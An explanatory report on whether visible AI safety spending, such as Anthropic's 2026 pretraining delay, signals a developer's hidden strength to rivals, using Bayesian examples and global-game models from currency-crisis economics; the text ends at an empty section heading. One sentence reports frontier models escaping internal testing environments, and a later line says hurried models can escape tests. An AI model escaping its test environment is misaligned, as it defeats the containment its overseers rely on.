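# Do Visible AI Safety Investments Reveal a Developer's Strength and Speed Up Its Rivals?

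## What rivals can see and what they might infer

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, compete to build stronger ones and also spend money, staff time and computing power on preventing accidents and misuse. Rivals watch the part of this spending that is public. When a developer restricts a model or enlarges its safety programme, a competitor may ask what the developer must have built to need such protection. If the competitor concludes that it has fallen behind, it may work faster, and the safety measure will have sped up the race. It may instead conclude that the technology is dangerous and hold back, or it may learn very little.

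In November 2026, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, made a safety investment that its rivals could see. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. StanislavKrym (2026) reposted the passage on the discussion site LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. The delay was to last at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to improve the security around its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its makers intend). Amodei added that no safety incident had prompted the delay, and that six weeks is a lot in a race where the leading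 American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The few readers who commented on LessWrong disagreed about what the delay meant. One saw it as a sacrifice made out of caution and pointed out that Anthropic was also moving researchers from capability work to safety work. The same reader suspected that AI-assisted research was speeding up the leading Western companies and that they therefore worried less about Chinese competitors. Another asked whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have paused anyway. None of these comments comes from a rival developer, but a rival's analysts would have had to choose among much the same explanations.

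### What is visible and what is hidden

A *visible safety investment* is any money, staff, computing power, safeguard or delay that a developer devotes to safety and that outsiders can observe. Delay counts because the developer gives up speed. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) explains why competition should make such investments scarce. A company that cuts its safety work to move faster improves its own expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to cut as well. A large investment is therefore surprising under these conditions, and one possible explanation is that the developer is stronger than outsiders can see.

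*Hidden strength* is the capability of a developer's unreleased models, together with the developer's ability to keep its lead. The developer knows its hidden strength at least roughly, but rivals do not. By autumn 2026, this hidden strength was considerable. Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Two months later, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI thought some of their companies' unreleased models were too dangerous to release.

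Developers try to keep the details from rivals. METR, an independent evaluator, studied internal data at Anthropic to judge how far AI was accelerating the company's own research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR also read a private version of the company's August 2026 risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models had been low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early-warning threshold for automated research. Redaction offers only partial protection, because rivals can still see that Anthropic had something to redact.

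The *leak* is the change in rivals' beliefs about a developer's hidden strength caused by seeing it invest in safety. It does not include anything the developer publishes outright. For example, when Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, its *System Card* (2026) gave the model's test results, so rivals did not need to infer them. A developer can also leak without intending to. Rosenstock (2023) observes in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* that companies cannot choose which of their visible acts other people treat as signals, and that one act can mean different things to a regulator, a customer and a competitor.

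Amodei's essay was a *public signal*, information that every rival sees and knows the others see. A *private signal* is noisy information that only one rival has, such as the result of its own attempt at a similar model. The *precision* of either kind of signal is its accuracy, measured as one divided by the variance of its error. If a rival's estimate of a competitor's lead has an error with a standard deviation of two months, the variance is 4 and the precision is 0.25. If the rival cuts the standard deviation to one month, the precision rises to 1. A rival with a precise private signal learns less from a public one.

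A public signal can still be imprecise. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had delayed training, whereas CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported that it had delayed the release. The essay describes the six weeks as a delay in pretraining, although Amodei also described separate pauses in the release and internal use of other models. The difference matters to a rival because a delayed release implies that the model already exists, while delayed pretraining implies that it does not.

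### Strength, danger or caution

A rival that sees a developer invest in safety could infer that the developer is strong, that the technology is dangerous, or that the developer is cautious. Each inference affects the rival's pace differently.

Suppose the rival takes the investment as a sign of strength and concludes that the developer has built something too capable for ordinary safeguards. The rival's response then depends on whether the lead is *contestable*, meaning that a rival could still overturn it by moving faster. If it is, catching up early becomes more valuable, which gives the rival a reason for *pursuit*, a decision to bring forward or enlarge its capability work in response to news. If the lead looks out of reach, the belief may discourage the rival from trying to catch up.

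Evidence of danger gives rivals a reason to slow down. If a developer discovers that models of a certain kind break out of their test environments or help attackers, a rival planning a similar model should expect similar trouble. CyberScoop noted that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and others had escaped internal testing environments over the summer of 2026. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026), a formal model of disclosure, separates news of danger from news of progress. A confirmed hazard lowers the rival's payoff from accelerating and inferred progress raises it, so the rival accelerates only if the effect of the progress is larger. The two kinds of news are hard to separate in practice, because advanced projects are more likely to produce dangerous findings.

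A developer may be cautious for reasons unrelated to its models. It may care more about accidents than its peers do, or it may want to reassure customers and legislators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic's safety work had drawn accusations of hype and of regulatory capture, an attempt to bend regulation to the company's own advantage. A rival that believes the caution is real still learns that a competitor will be slower for a while. It could use that time to gain ground, or it could relax. It could also copy the example, as Anthropic hopes. Amodei described the company's aim as "showing by example that responsible practices are possible".

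Copying a developer's caution is attractive only if the caution is real. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two profit-maximising firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Each firm chooses between *racing*, developing at full speed, and *pacing*, advancing capability only as fast as safety improves. The firms can restrain themselves without any government if the risk of a shared disaster is high enough. Restraint is harder to sustain when each firm's progress stays hidden until deployment, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before the other responds. A rival that reads about a six-week delay faces much the same problem, because it cannot see inside the company.

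The explanations can also be true at the same time. At an event at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Amodei recalled that Anthropic had held back its first version of Claude for roughly six months, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. The company was unsure how safe the model was and whether it wanted to start a race. By his account, Anthropic had a model strong enough to start a race, doubts about the technology, and a willingness to wait.

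### How much an investment reveals

How far a rival should move towards the strength explanation depends on how often strong developers make such an investment compared with weak ones. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a rival gives a developer a 30% chance of being strong. The rival believes that strong developers spend heavily on safety 60% of the time and weak ones 30% of the time. It then observes heavy spending. Out of 100 such developers, 30 would be strong, and 18 of those would spend heavily. The other 70 would be weak, and 21 of those would spend heavily. So 18 of the 39 heavy spenders are strong, or about 46%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

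P(strong | heavy spending) = (0.30 × 0.60) / (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.30) = 0.18 / 0.39 ≈ 0.46

The rival's belief has risen by 16 percentage points, which is the leak, although it should still think the developer more likely weak than strong. Other assumptions about who spends give quite different results from the same 30% starting point:

| Share of strong developers that spend heavily | Share of weak developers that spend heavily | Belief in strength after heavy spending |
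|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 46% |
| 6% | 3% | 46% |
| 90% | 10% | 79% |
| 60% | 60% | 30% |
| 30% | 60% | 18% |

What rivals can infer about a developer's strength from an investment depends only on the ratio between the two shares. If strong developers are twice as likely as weak ones to make an investment, seeing it tells rivals the same amount whether it is rare or common. Where strong developers prefer to keep quiet and weak ones want to look impressive, as in the last row, heavy spending is evidence of weakness.

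If a rule makes every developer, strong or weak, spend equally, the spending reveals nothing about a developer's strength, and the rival's belief stays at 30%. But if the rule applies only above a certain level of capability, compliance would reveal that a developer had reached that level.

Rivals can also learn from low spending. In the original example, a developer that does not spend heavily has about a 20% chance of being strong (12 out of 61). Averaged over both possible observations, weighted by how likely each is, the rival's belief equals the 30% it held before looking. Cutting visible safety work therefore does not stop rivals who understand this pattern from drawing conclusions about the developer's strength.

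A rival can infer less from heavy safety spending if the developer is known for caution. Such a developer might spend heavily 80% of the time if strong and 70% of the time if weak, so heavy spending would raise the rival's belief that it is strong from 30% to only about 33%. A developer known for carelessness might spend heavily 40% of the time if strong and 5% if weak, and the same belief would rise from 30% to 77%. On this reasoning, Anthropic's delay should have shifted its rivals' beliefs less than the same delay would have at a company with no record of such steps, though nobody has measured how often strong and weak developers actually spend heavily.

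Finally, the rival's prior belief matters. The same evidence that raised the other rival's confidence in a developer's strength from 30% to 46% would raise the confidence of a rival who was already 90% sure to about 95%.

### Speed, accidents and welfare

A rival may change its beliefs without changing its behaviour. If it would speed up only when it thought the developer more likely strong than weak, it would keep to its plans at a 46% chance that the developer is strong. A faster rival also does not always mean a worse outcome. The rival's speed, the chance of an accident, and overall welfare need separate assessment, because a safety investment can improve one and worsen another.

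A rival's speed has to be compared with how fast it would have moved anyway. A training run that starts the week after a competitor's announcement may have been planned months earlier. Whatever a rival comes to believe about its competitors, it can speed up only if it has some slack in staff, computing power or schedule.

Ding gives a numerical example in which public safety warnings lower the overall probability of an accident by 0.0244 percentage points, even though 60.61% of them set off pursuit. Each warning allows outsiders to protect themselves, which cuts the accident probability by 3 percentage points. When pursuit occurs, the added haste raises the probability by 4 points, or about 2.4 points per warning on average. Warnings would still reduce accidents on balance as long as pursuit followed fewer than 75% of them. The total effect is tiny because laboratories in the example issue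 a warning only about 4% of the time. Ding chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism rather than to estimate real risks, but they show how an observer who tracked only the rival's speed could wrongly conclude that warnings make accidents more likely.

How much danger a faster rival adds is open to dispute. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the risk depends on how far the most capable firm is ahead of the state of safety, so a trailing firm that speeds up adds no risk until it overtakes the leader or provokes the leader into moving faster. Ding assumes that any acceleration by the rival raises the risk. That assumption seems better for accidents caused by carelessness, since a model that the second-placed company builds in a hurry can also escape its tests.

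Overall welfare depends on the accident risk, what people gain from the technology and what the precautions cost. Ding notes that a ranking by social surplus would have to count the value of faster innovation, the expense of verifying a warning and the cost of any public money spent on rewarding it. Faster innovation could be very valuable. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and if he is right, a delay postpones cures and a rival's pursuit may bring some of them forward. These gains must be weighed against the losses that an accident would impose on people outside the industry. Fudenberg and Koh leave those losses out of their firms' calculations, because a disaster in their model costs the two firms only their future profits.

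## When a costly public act reveals strength to many rivals at once

A leading developer usually has several rivals, and one rival's best response to news about the leader may depend on what the others do. If no single rival could overturn the lead but several together could, each must guess how the others will interpret the same announcement. Economists study such problems with a *global game*, a coordination game in which each player receives a slightly different noisy signal of the underlying state. They have applied it mainly to currency crises, bank runs and political upheaval. The results below come from that work, and none of the papers concerns AI.

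### Attacks on a currency

*Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks* (Morris and Shin, 1998) models a government that holds its currency at a fixed exchange rate while many small speculators decide whether to bet against it. A bet costs a fee and pays off if the currency falls. The government gives up the fixed rate when defending it costs more than it is worth. That cost rises with the number of speculators who bet against the currency and falls with the strength of the economy.

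If the economy is very weak, the government will give up even if nobody attacks. If it is very strong, the currency would fall so little that an attacker could not recover the fee. Between these extremes, an attack by everyone succeeds and an attack by a few fails, so each speculator wants to do what the others do. This is *strategic complementarity*, in which each player gains more from an action when others also take it. If all the speculators know exactly how strong the economy is, and know that the others know, then both a full attack and no attack are possible in this middle range, and the theory cannot predict which will occur.

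Morris and Shin then gave each speculator a private signal of the economy's strength that could be slightly wrong. This left only one outcome at each level of strength. The government abandons the fixed rate if strength is below a certain threshold and keeps it if strength is above. Speculators with the worst signals attack regardless of what the others do. Those with slightly better signals expect many others to be in that position, so they attack too, and the same reasoning extends to still better signals. Speculators with very good signals never attack, and similar reasoning extends from them to worse signals. The two lines of reasoning meet at a single signal, below which speculators attack and above which they don't.

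When the errors are very small, the threshold has a simple form:

floating rate at the threshold = fixed rate − 2 × fee

The 2 is there because a speculator right at the threshold thinks the government is equally likely to defend the fixed rate or abandon it, so the possible gain must be twice the fee. Suppose the fixed rate is 1, the currency would otherwise trade at a price equal to the economy's strength, and the fee is 0.1. The threshold is then 0.8, where an attacker has an even chance of gaining 0.2. Doubling the fee lowers the threshold to 0.6, so fewer economies are successfully attacked.

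Small errors have this large effect because they destroy *common knowledge*, the condition in which everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Suppose the government can hold out when nobody attacks if its strength is at least 0.3, and each speculator's signal of that strength can be wrong by up to 0.01. A speculator with a signal above 0.31 knows that strength exceeds 0.3. The speculator needs a signal above 0.33 to know that all the others know it too, because two people's signals can differ by 0.02. Each further layer requires a signal another 0.02 higher, so at some layer the speculator's signal is too low.

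A public announcement can restore common knowledge. Morris and Shin thought the Clinton administration's $40 billion rescue package for the Mexican peso worked more because it was so public than because of the sum. A developer's public safety measure could likewise restore common knowledge among its rivals.

### A defence that carries information

The government in this model only reacts to an attack. In *Signaling in a Global Game* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2006), the defender acts first. The defender is a policy maker who protects a status quo, such as a fixed exchange rate, against a very large number of small agents. The policy maker's strength, θ, is the largest share of agents that can attack without overturning the status quo. If θ is 0.5, the status quo survives unless more than half the agents attack.

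The game has three stages:

1. The policy maker learns θ and publicly chooses a policy r, which is the cost each agent must pay to attack. The lowest possible level is r₀. Raising r above r₀ costs the policy maker C(r), which grows with r.
2. Each agent sees r and receives a private signal x = θ + σξ, where ξ is a random error and σ sets the size of the errors. All agents then decide at the same moment whether to attack.
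3. The policy maker sees the share A of agents who attacked and abandons the status quo if A is greater than θ.

An agent who stays out receives 0. An agent who attacks receives 1 − r if the status quo falls and −r if it survives, so attacking is worthwhile when the chance of success is greater than r. The policy maker receives θ − A − C(r) if the status quo survives and −C(r) if it falls, so a stronger policy maker also values the status quo more.

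Consider first what happens if the policy maker cannot choose r, so that r conveys nothing. Suppose agents attack when their signals fall below some cutoff. At the threshold strength, the share of agents with signals below the cutoff exactly equals θ. An agent whose signal lies right at the cutoff must also think that the chance of success equals r. With every strength equally likely beforehand, that chance is one minus the share attacking at the threshold. Together the two conditions give

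threshold strength = 1 − r

In the formula, the threshold does not depend on the size of the errors. Raising r from 0.4 to 0.55 would lower the threshold from 0.6 to 0.45, which seems to favour a strong defence, but only if agents learn nothing from the policy maker's decision to raise r.

Agents who see an expensive defence can conclude that the policy maker is of intermediate strength, because only such a policy maker would pay for one. If the policy maker were very weak, defending the status quo would cost more than the status quo is worth to it. If it were very strong, the attack would be so small that tolerating it would be better than paying for a defence.

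### Why expectations decide the outcome

Angeletos and colleagues found that this game has two kinds of equilibrium. An equilibrium is a set of strategies and matching beliefs in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone. F is the function that gives the share of errors ξ below any value, and F⁻¹ is its inverse.

In the *inactive-policy equilibrium*, agents ignore r and the policy maker always leaves it at r₀. The status quo falls when strength is below θ₀, and agents attack when their signals are below x₀:

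θ₀ = 1 − r₀

x₀ = 1 − r₀ + σF⁻¹(1 − r₀)

In an *active-policy equilibrium*, agents treat some higher level r₁ as a sufficient defence. If they see r₁, they do not attack. If they see anything less, they attack when their signals are below x₁. The policy maker then has no use for any level between r₀ and r₁, which would cost money without reducing the attack, or for any level above r₁. It raises r to r₁ only when its strength lies between θ₁ and θ₂:

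θ₁ = C(r₁)

θ₂ = θ₁ + σ[F⁻¹(1 − r₀θ₁/(1 − r₀)) − F⁻¹(θ₁)]

x₁ = θ₂ + σF⁻¹(θ₁)

At strength θ₁, the cost of the defence equals the value of the status quo, so weaker policy makers give up. At θ₂, the cost equals the harm from the attack that would follow if the policy maker did nothing, so stronger ones do not defend. An agent who sees no defence and has a signal of exactly x₁ knows that strength is either below θ₁ or above θ₂. The remaining condition is that, for this agent, the probability that strength is below θ₁ equals r₀. There is one such equilibrium for each r₁ above r₀ whose cost is at most 1 − r₀.

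The policy maker's strength, the costs and the signals do not determine which equilibrium holds. If agents ignore a defence, no policy maker mounts one, and agents who see r₀ correctly infer nothing from it. If agents expect only intermediate policy makers to choose r₁, they infer from r₁ that the status quo will survive and stay out, which makes the defence worthwhile for exactly those policy makers. In both cases the expectations are self-fulfilling. Angeletos and colleagues call this a policy trap, because the policy maker cannot choose how agents will interpret its actions.

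Both kinds of equilibrium survive when agents observe r with error, as long as the errors are small enough. In one variant, each agent's error is small and limited in size. In another, errors can be of any size and some agents receive readings unrelated to the true policy, so no reading makes an agent certain of anything, and some agents attack even after a strong defence. The second variant also avoids a common objection to signalling models, that their results depend on arbitrary assumptions about how people would interpret a move that should never happen. It needs no such assumption because every reading can occur in normal play.

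### A worked example

Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution, r₀ is 0.4 and a defence costs C(r) = 2(r − 0.4). In the inactive equilibrium, the status quo falls whenever strength is below 0.6.

Now suppose agents regard r₁ = 0.55 as a sufficient defence. It costs 2 × 0.15 = 0.3, so θ₁ = 0.3. To find the upper limit, θ₂, we first calculate r₀θ₁/(1 − r₀) = 0.4 × 0.3/0.6 = 0.2. The inverse normal function is 0.842 at 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and −0.524 at 0.3, a difference of 1.366, so θ₂ = 0.3 + 1.366σ. Policy makers with strengths from 0.3 to about 0.437 defend the status quo when σ = 0.1, but only those from 0.3 to about 0.314 do so when σ = 0.01. In both cases, the status quo falls only if the policy maker's strength is below 0.3.

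The next table shows the choices facing four policy makers when σ = 0.1. If agents see no defence, they attack when their signals are below about 0.384.

| Strength | Share attacking if there is no defence | Payoff without a defence | Payoff with a defence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 97% | 0 | −0.10 | No defence; status quo falls |
| 0.40 | 44% | 0 | 0.10 | Defence; status quo survives |
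| 0.42 | 36% | 0.06 | 0.12 | Defence; status quo survives |
| 0.50 | 12% | 0.38 | 0.20 | No defence; status quo survives |

The policy maker at 0.40 would lose the status quo without a defence. The one at 0.42 would keep it, but defends to avoid a damaging attack. The one at 0.50 keeps the status quo without defending, although it would have lost it in the inactive equilibrium. An agent who sees no defence in the active equilibrium knows that an attack can succeed only if strength is below 0.3, and an agent with a signal near 0.5 thinks that unlikely. So agents' expectations about what a defence means also change what they infer when they see none.

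Other values of r₁ also work. If agents accept 0.45, the status quo falls only when the policy maker's strength is below 0.1. If they insist on 0.65, it falls when strength is below 0.5. At 0.7, the highest possible level, the threshold returns to 0.6. A more demanding standard therefore saves fewer policy makers. *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game* (Lukyanov, 2025) solves a version with uniformly distributed errors and finds that some strong policy makers who do not defend can still gain from a higher standard if agents' signals are noisy enough.

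### Translating the model to AI

No published model appears to treat AI safety spending as a signal in a global game. The application below is this report's own, and the theorems hold only to the extent that safety spending fits their assumptions.

| Currency model | AI development |
|---|---|
| Policy maker | Leading developer |
| Status quo | The developer's lead |
| Strength θ | Hidden strength, measured by the share of rivals whose combined push the lead can withstand |
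| Agents | Rival developers |
| Attack | An all-out push to overtake the leader |
| Baseline cost r₀ | What a push costs a rival, relative to its gain if the lead falls |
| Raising r at cost C(r) | Visible safety spending |
| Private signal x | A rival's own estimate of the leader's strength |

Under this translation, visible safety spending would reveal that a leader has intermediate strength. In the example with σ = 0.1, one rival might have a private signal of 0.2 and another a signal of 0.6. After seeing the spending, both would place the leader between 0.3 and 0.437, so the first would raise its estimate of the leader's strength and the second would lower it.

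Both rivals would then hold back, because a push is worthwhile only if the lead is going to fall. Angeletos and Pavan (2013), in *Selection-free predictions in global games with endogenous information and multiple equilibria*, proved for a broader family of these games that no agent attacks after a defence that is part of an equilibrium. The policy maker can foresee how agents will respond, so it would not defend the status quo if it expected to lose it anyway.

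A measure could still provoke rivals under this result. Angeletos and colleagues describe another inactive equilibrium in which agents would answer any unexpected defence with a larger attack. The policy maker knows this, so it never mounts such a defence and the larger attack never happens. Lukyanov suggests that a strong defence by a middling policy maker can be a "signal of fear" that invites attack. That could describe a policy maker who misjudges its audience, but in the equilibrium he solves, the attack stops once r reaches the expected level. On this theory, a developer whose visible safety spending speeds up its rivals has either made a mistake or had some other reason to spend.

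The model also leaves out one reason rivals might speed up. Its agents attack weak defenders, so evidence of strength makes them less likely to attack. A developer, by contrast, might speed up in response to a competitor's strength because it can still take the lead. In a model of that response, extra effort has to be more valuable when the leader is stronger, at least over some range.

It is uncertain whether AI rivals face strategic complementarity. Speculators who attack a currency together all profit when it falls. But if three developers push to catch the leader and one overtakes it, the other two may gain little, so a rival that expects the others to push hard might have less reason to join them. Complementarity is more plausible when rivals can erode a lead together, for example by drawing away the leader's customers and staff until it can no longer afford the next training run. If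 rivals' efforts mostly compete with one another, the main reason for the multiple equilibria disappears.

Safety spending also differs from a rise in interest rates because it does not usually raise competitors' costs, whereas higher rates make it more expensive to bet against a currency. This difference matters less than it seems, because spending can work entirely through what it reveals. Angeletos and colleagues show that multiple equilibria also arise when the defence is pure "money burning", an expense that hurts the policy maker and leaves the agents' payoffs unchanged.

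Some safety measures affect the lead directly. Better security around model weights makes the lead harder to steal, much as borrowing foreign reserves helps a central bank withstand an attack. Angeletos and colleagues allow for a defence that strengthens the status quo in this way, but neither they nor Angeletos and Pavan allow for one that weakens it, as a delay in training weakens a lead. Anthropic's six-week delay, taken partly to improve security, had both effects. It is an open question whether these equilibria exist for a measure that weakens the lead.

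### One rival, a few or many

The model has so many agents that no single one affects the outcome. Angeletos and colleagues also considered a single large agent who can bring down any status quo with a strength below 1. This agent does not have to predict what others will do, so it attacks if its signal shows that strength is below 1, however much the policy maker spends. As the errors in its signal shrink towards zero, only one outcome remains, in which the status quo falls whenever strength is below 1.

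In the worked example, the threshold would rise from 0.3 or 0.6 to 1, and a defence at r₁ = 0.55 would deter nobody. A leader with one serious competitor could not use visible safety spending to discourage that competitor in the way the model describes. Frontier AI lies between the two cases, because a few large companies could overtake the leader. The argument for multiple equilibria is strongest when no rival could succeed alone.

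Kyriazis and Lou (2022), in *The Signaling Role of Leaders in Global Games*, a preliminary draft, studied a finite group of at least two followers. Their leader wants the followers to copy its action, as when a country adopts a green technology and hopes that others will do the same. Everyone chooses whether to invest, and each investor receives

θ + share of the other players who invest − 1

where θ now measures how worthwhile the investment is. The leader knows θ and moves first. Followers who see it invest learn that θ is above some threshold, and each also knows that at least one other player has already joined.

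If two followers knew θ exactly, two outcomes would be possible for any θ between 0 and 0.5: everyone invests, or nobody does. Kyriazis and Lou show that if the followers' signals are noisy enough, only the better outcome remains, and everyone invests whenever investing together is worthwhile. Signalling therefore does not always produce multiple equilibria.

This second model could also describe a developer that slows down and hopes its rivals will follow. Investing would mean slowing down, and θ would stand for how worthwhile caution is, which depends partly on how dangerous the technology is. The followers would take the leader's delay as evidence that caution is worthwhile, which would encourage them to slow down too. Amodei said he hoped for a similar effect. This result requires that followers gain more from caution when others are also cautious. A company that mainly wants to win the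 race may prefer to speed up while its competitors wait.

Rivals learn different things from the same delay in the two models: the leader's ability to defend its position in one, and the value of joining it in the other. A rival unsure of the leader's motive may not know which model applies.

### When safety spending has other purposes

A developer may spend on safety because its model is dangerous, not to deter anyone. More capable models can do more damage, so stronger developers probably need to spend more for this reason. The strongest developer would then spend the most, whereas in the active equilibrium the strongest policy makers spend nothing extra.

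In an extreme case, every developer spends exactly one tenth of its strength on safety, purely to prevent accidents. Rivals who see a developer spend 0.05 can work out that its strength is 0.5, and because the spending is public, that strength becomes common knowledge. Suppose a push still reduces each rival's payoff by 0.4. If all the rivals push, they overturn the lead and each gains 0.6. If only one pushes, the lead survives and that rival loses 0.4. So either all of them or none of them might push, as in the currency model without private errors. As long as the rivals' efforts are complementary, even common knowledge of the developer's strength does not determine what they do.

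In practice, spending tracks strength less closely, so rivals would learn only roughly how strong the developer is. Some of that information would come from spending on its safety needs, and some from any spending meant to impress competitors. A rival that assumed the developer was spending only to deter others could mistake a very strong developer for an average one.

Which developers spend also depends on what they stand to lose. In the basic model, stronger policy makers value the status quo more. Angeletos and colleagues also consider a case in which policy makers of every strength value it equally. The ones who defend it are then the weakest of those who can still save it. With the numbers used above, σ = 0.1 and a status quo worth 0.5 to every policy maker, those with strengths from 0 to about 0.2 would pay for a defence. The same expenditure that earlier indicated a strength of 0.3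 to 0.437 would then indicate weakness.

A leader might well value its lead this way, since a company whose investors will abandon it if it falls behind may care as much about a narrow lead as a secure one. In another example from Angeletos and colleagues, the weakest countries suffer most from a currency collapse, and again the weakest of those that can be saved intervene. If stronger policy makers can defend more easily, those who defend may fall into several separate ranges of strength, and an observer could not tell from the act alone which range a defender was in.

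If the errors in agents' signals can be any size, there are also equilibria in which every policy maker stronger than some threshold θ₁ takes the costly action, because agents would attack any that did not, however strong it appeared. The AI industry would resemble this if rivals immediately challenged any developer without a safety programme. Visible spending would then show that a developer was above some minimum strength.

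Angeletos and Pavan consider such equilibria implausible and assume them away. They point out that these equilibria can break down if there is even a small chance that some very strong policy makers cannot raise r. Agents with excellent signals could then attribute the missing defence to this inability and would no longer attack. The same objection applies to some extent in AI, where a strong company might keep its safety work confidential. But customers, insurers or regulators could also demand visible safety work from every leading company, regardless of rivals' threats.

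### Predictions that hold in every equilibrium

An observer of a real industry usually cannot tell which equilibrium the players expect. To find out what can still be predicted, Angeletos and Pavan ruled out the patterns of behaviour that cannot occur in any equilibrium, then averaged over the rest, using arbitrary probabilities for which one the players have settled on.

Their method gives a clear relationship between strength and survival. Suppose an observer of the worked example thinks agents are equally likely to require a defence of 0.45, 0.55 or 0.65. The status quo then falls if the policy maker's strength is below 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5, respectively. A policy maker with a strength of 0.2 therefore has a two-thirds chance of losing it, one with 0.4 has a one-third chance, and one with 0.55 is safe. Other probabilities would change these figures, but a stronger policy maker would never be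 more likely to lose the status quo than a weaker one. In every equilibrium of the example, the status quo survives if strength is above 0.6.

A second prediction is that only policy makers of intermediate strength mount a defence. In principle, an analyst could test this on AI developers by comparing their safety spending with the models they later release, which often reveal their hidden strength. If the strongest developers had regularly spent the most, deterrence as Angeletos and Pavan model it would be a poor explanation. A better one would be that developers spend in proportion to danger.

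Defences also become rarer as agents' information improves. In the example, cutting σ, the standard deviation of the errors in agents' private signals, from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the width of the range of policy makers who defend from 0.137 to 0.014. A policy maker just above the threshold has less need to defend when almost all agents already know that an attack would fail. Even when the errors are tiny, whether the status quo survives can still depend on expectations. If AI companies can estimate one another's progress accurately, spending to deter rivals should be unusual, and frequent visible safety spending would point to other motives.

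These predictions depend on agents having at least slightly different information. If all information were common knowledge, almost any pattern would be possible in the range of strengths where the outcome depends on the attack. A stronger policy maker could fall while a weaker one survived, and a policy maker could mount a defence at any strength in that range where it was not obviously a waste of money.

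Angeletos and Pavan also compared a policy maker who can decide on a defence after learning its strength with one who cannot. Having the option creates many equilibria where there was only one. Weak policy makers are never worse off with it, because some equilibria save them and the others leave them where they were. Strong ones are worse off in some equilibria if agents read the absence of a defence as a bad sign and attack in greater numbers. This risk disappears when agents' signals are precise enough.

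A policy maker who commits to a level of r before learning its own strength also avoids the multiple equilibria, because its choice can't reveal that strength. An AI developer could do the same by fixing its safety budget before it knows how capable its next model will be, and keeping to that budget regardless of the result. The developer would give up the chance to reassure or deter rivals later, and the budget might be too small if the model proved more dangerous than expected.

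## How precise rivals' own information must be

In the 1998 currency model, speculators had slightly different private signals and no public signal, so only one outcome was possible. AI developers see a good deal of public information about a leader, which can make more than one outcome possible unless their private information is precise enough.

Precision also affects whether public news leaves rivals better or worse off. This question is separate from how predictable the outcome is, and it has its own models and thresholds. An outcome can be easy to predict and still be worse for everyone than if the news had never come out.

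### Predicting what rivals will do

Take the same attack on a status quo of strength θ as before, and let c be what an attack costs an agent, relative to the gain if the status quo falls. Each agent has a private signal with a normally distributed error of standard deviation σₓ, and everyone sees a public signal z with an error of standard deviation σ_z. Angeletos and Werning, in *Crises and Prices* (2006), set out the standard condition, which they credit to Morris and Shin. The game has a single equilibrium for every value of the public signal if and only if

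σₓ ≤ √(2π) × σ_z²

The private error can be at most √(2π), or about 2.51, times the square of the public error. If the public error is 0.4, the limit is about 0.40, so private signals need only be about as precise as the public one. Halving the public error to 0.2 cuts the limit to a quarter, about 0.10. Private signals must then be about four times as precise as the public one, with precision measured as the inverse of variance.

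The condition comes from the same two requirements that gave the threshold in the game without a public signal. The only change is that agents now judge the chance of success by averaging the two signals in proportion to their precision. If θ\* is the threshold strength, the result is

Φ⁻¹(θ\*) − mθ\* = √(1 + σₓ²/σ_z²) × Φ⁻¹(1 − c) − mz, where m = σₓ/σ_z²

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Its slope is smallest at θ\* = 0.5, where it equals √(2π). If m is at most √(2π), the left side of the equation always rises with θ\*, so there is one solution. If m is greater, the left side falls over part of the range of θ\*, and some public signals give three solutions.

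The next table shows the solutions when the public error is 0.2 and c is 0.5. The status quo falls if its strength is below the threshold.

| Private error | Threshold if the public signal is 0.5 | Threshold if the public signal is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| 0.20 | 0.007, 0.50 or 0.99 | 0.001, 0.71 or 0.97 |

With a private error of 0.20, an observer who knew everything about the signals still could not tell whether a status quo of middling strength will survive. With an error of 0.10, there is only one outcome, but it depends heavily on the public signal. A slightly better public reading of 0.6 instead of 0.5 lowers the threshold from 0.50 to 0.11. Agents with very precise private signals largely ignore the public one. Because their signals differ, they also find it harder to guess what others will do, which is why the extra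 equilibria disappear.

The public error must account for everything rivals know in common. Guimarães and Morris (2005) state the same inequality for an investment game in which the shared knowledge is a common starting belief, with no announcement. For AI developers, shared knowledge would include released models and test scores as well as the latest safety measure. Suppose this shared knowledge has an error of 0.4 before a new safety measure, and each rival's private error is 0.2, below the limit of 0.40. A visible safety measure with an independent error of about 0.23 would reduce the combined public error to 0.2 and the limit to 0.10. The private error would then exceed the limit, so the rivals' behaviour would be harder to predict even though they would know more.

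### When players shape the public signal

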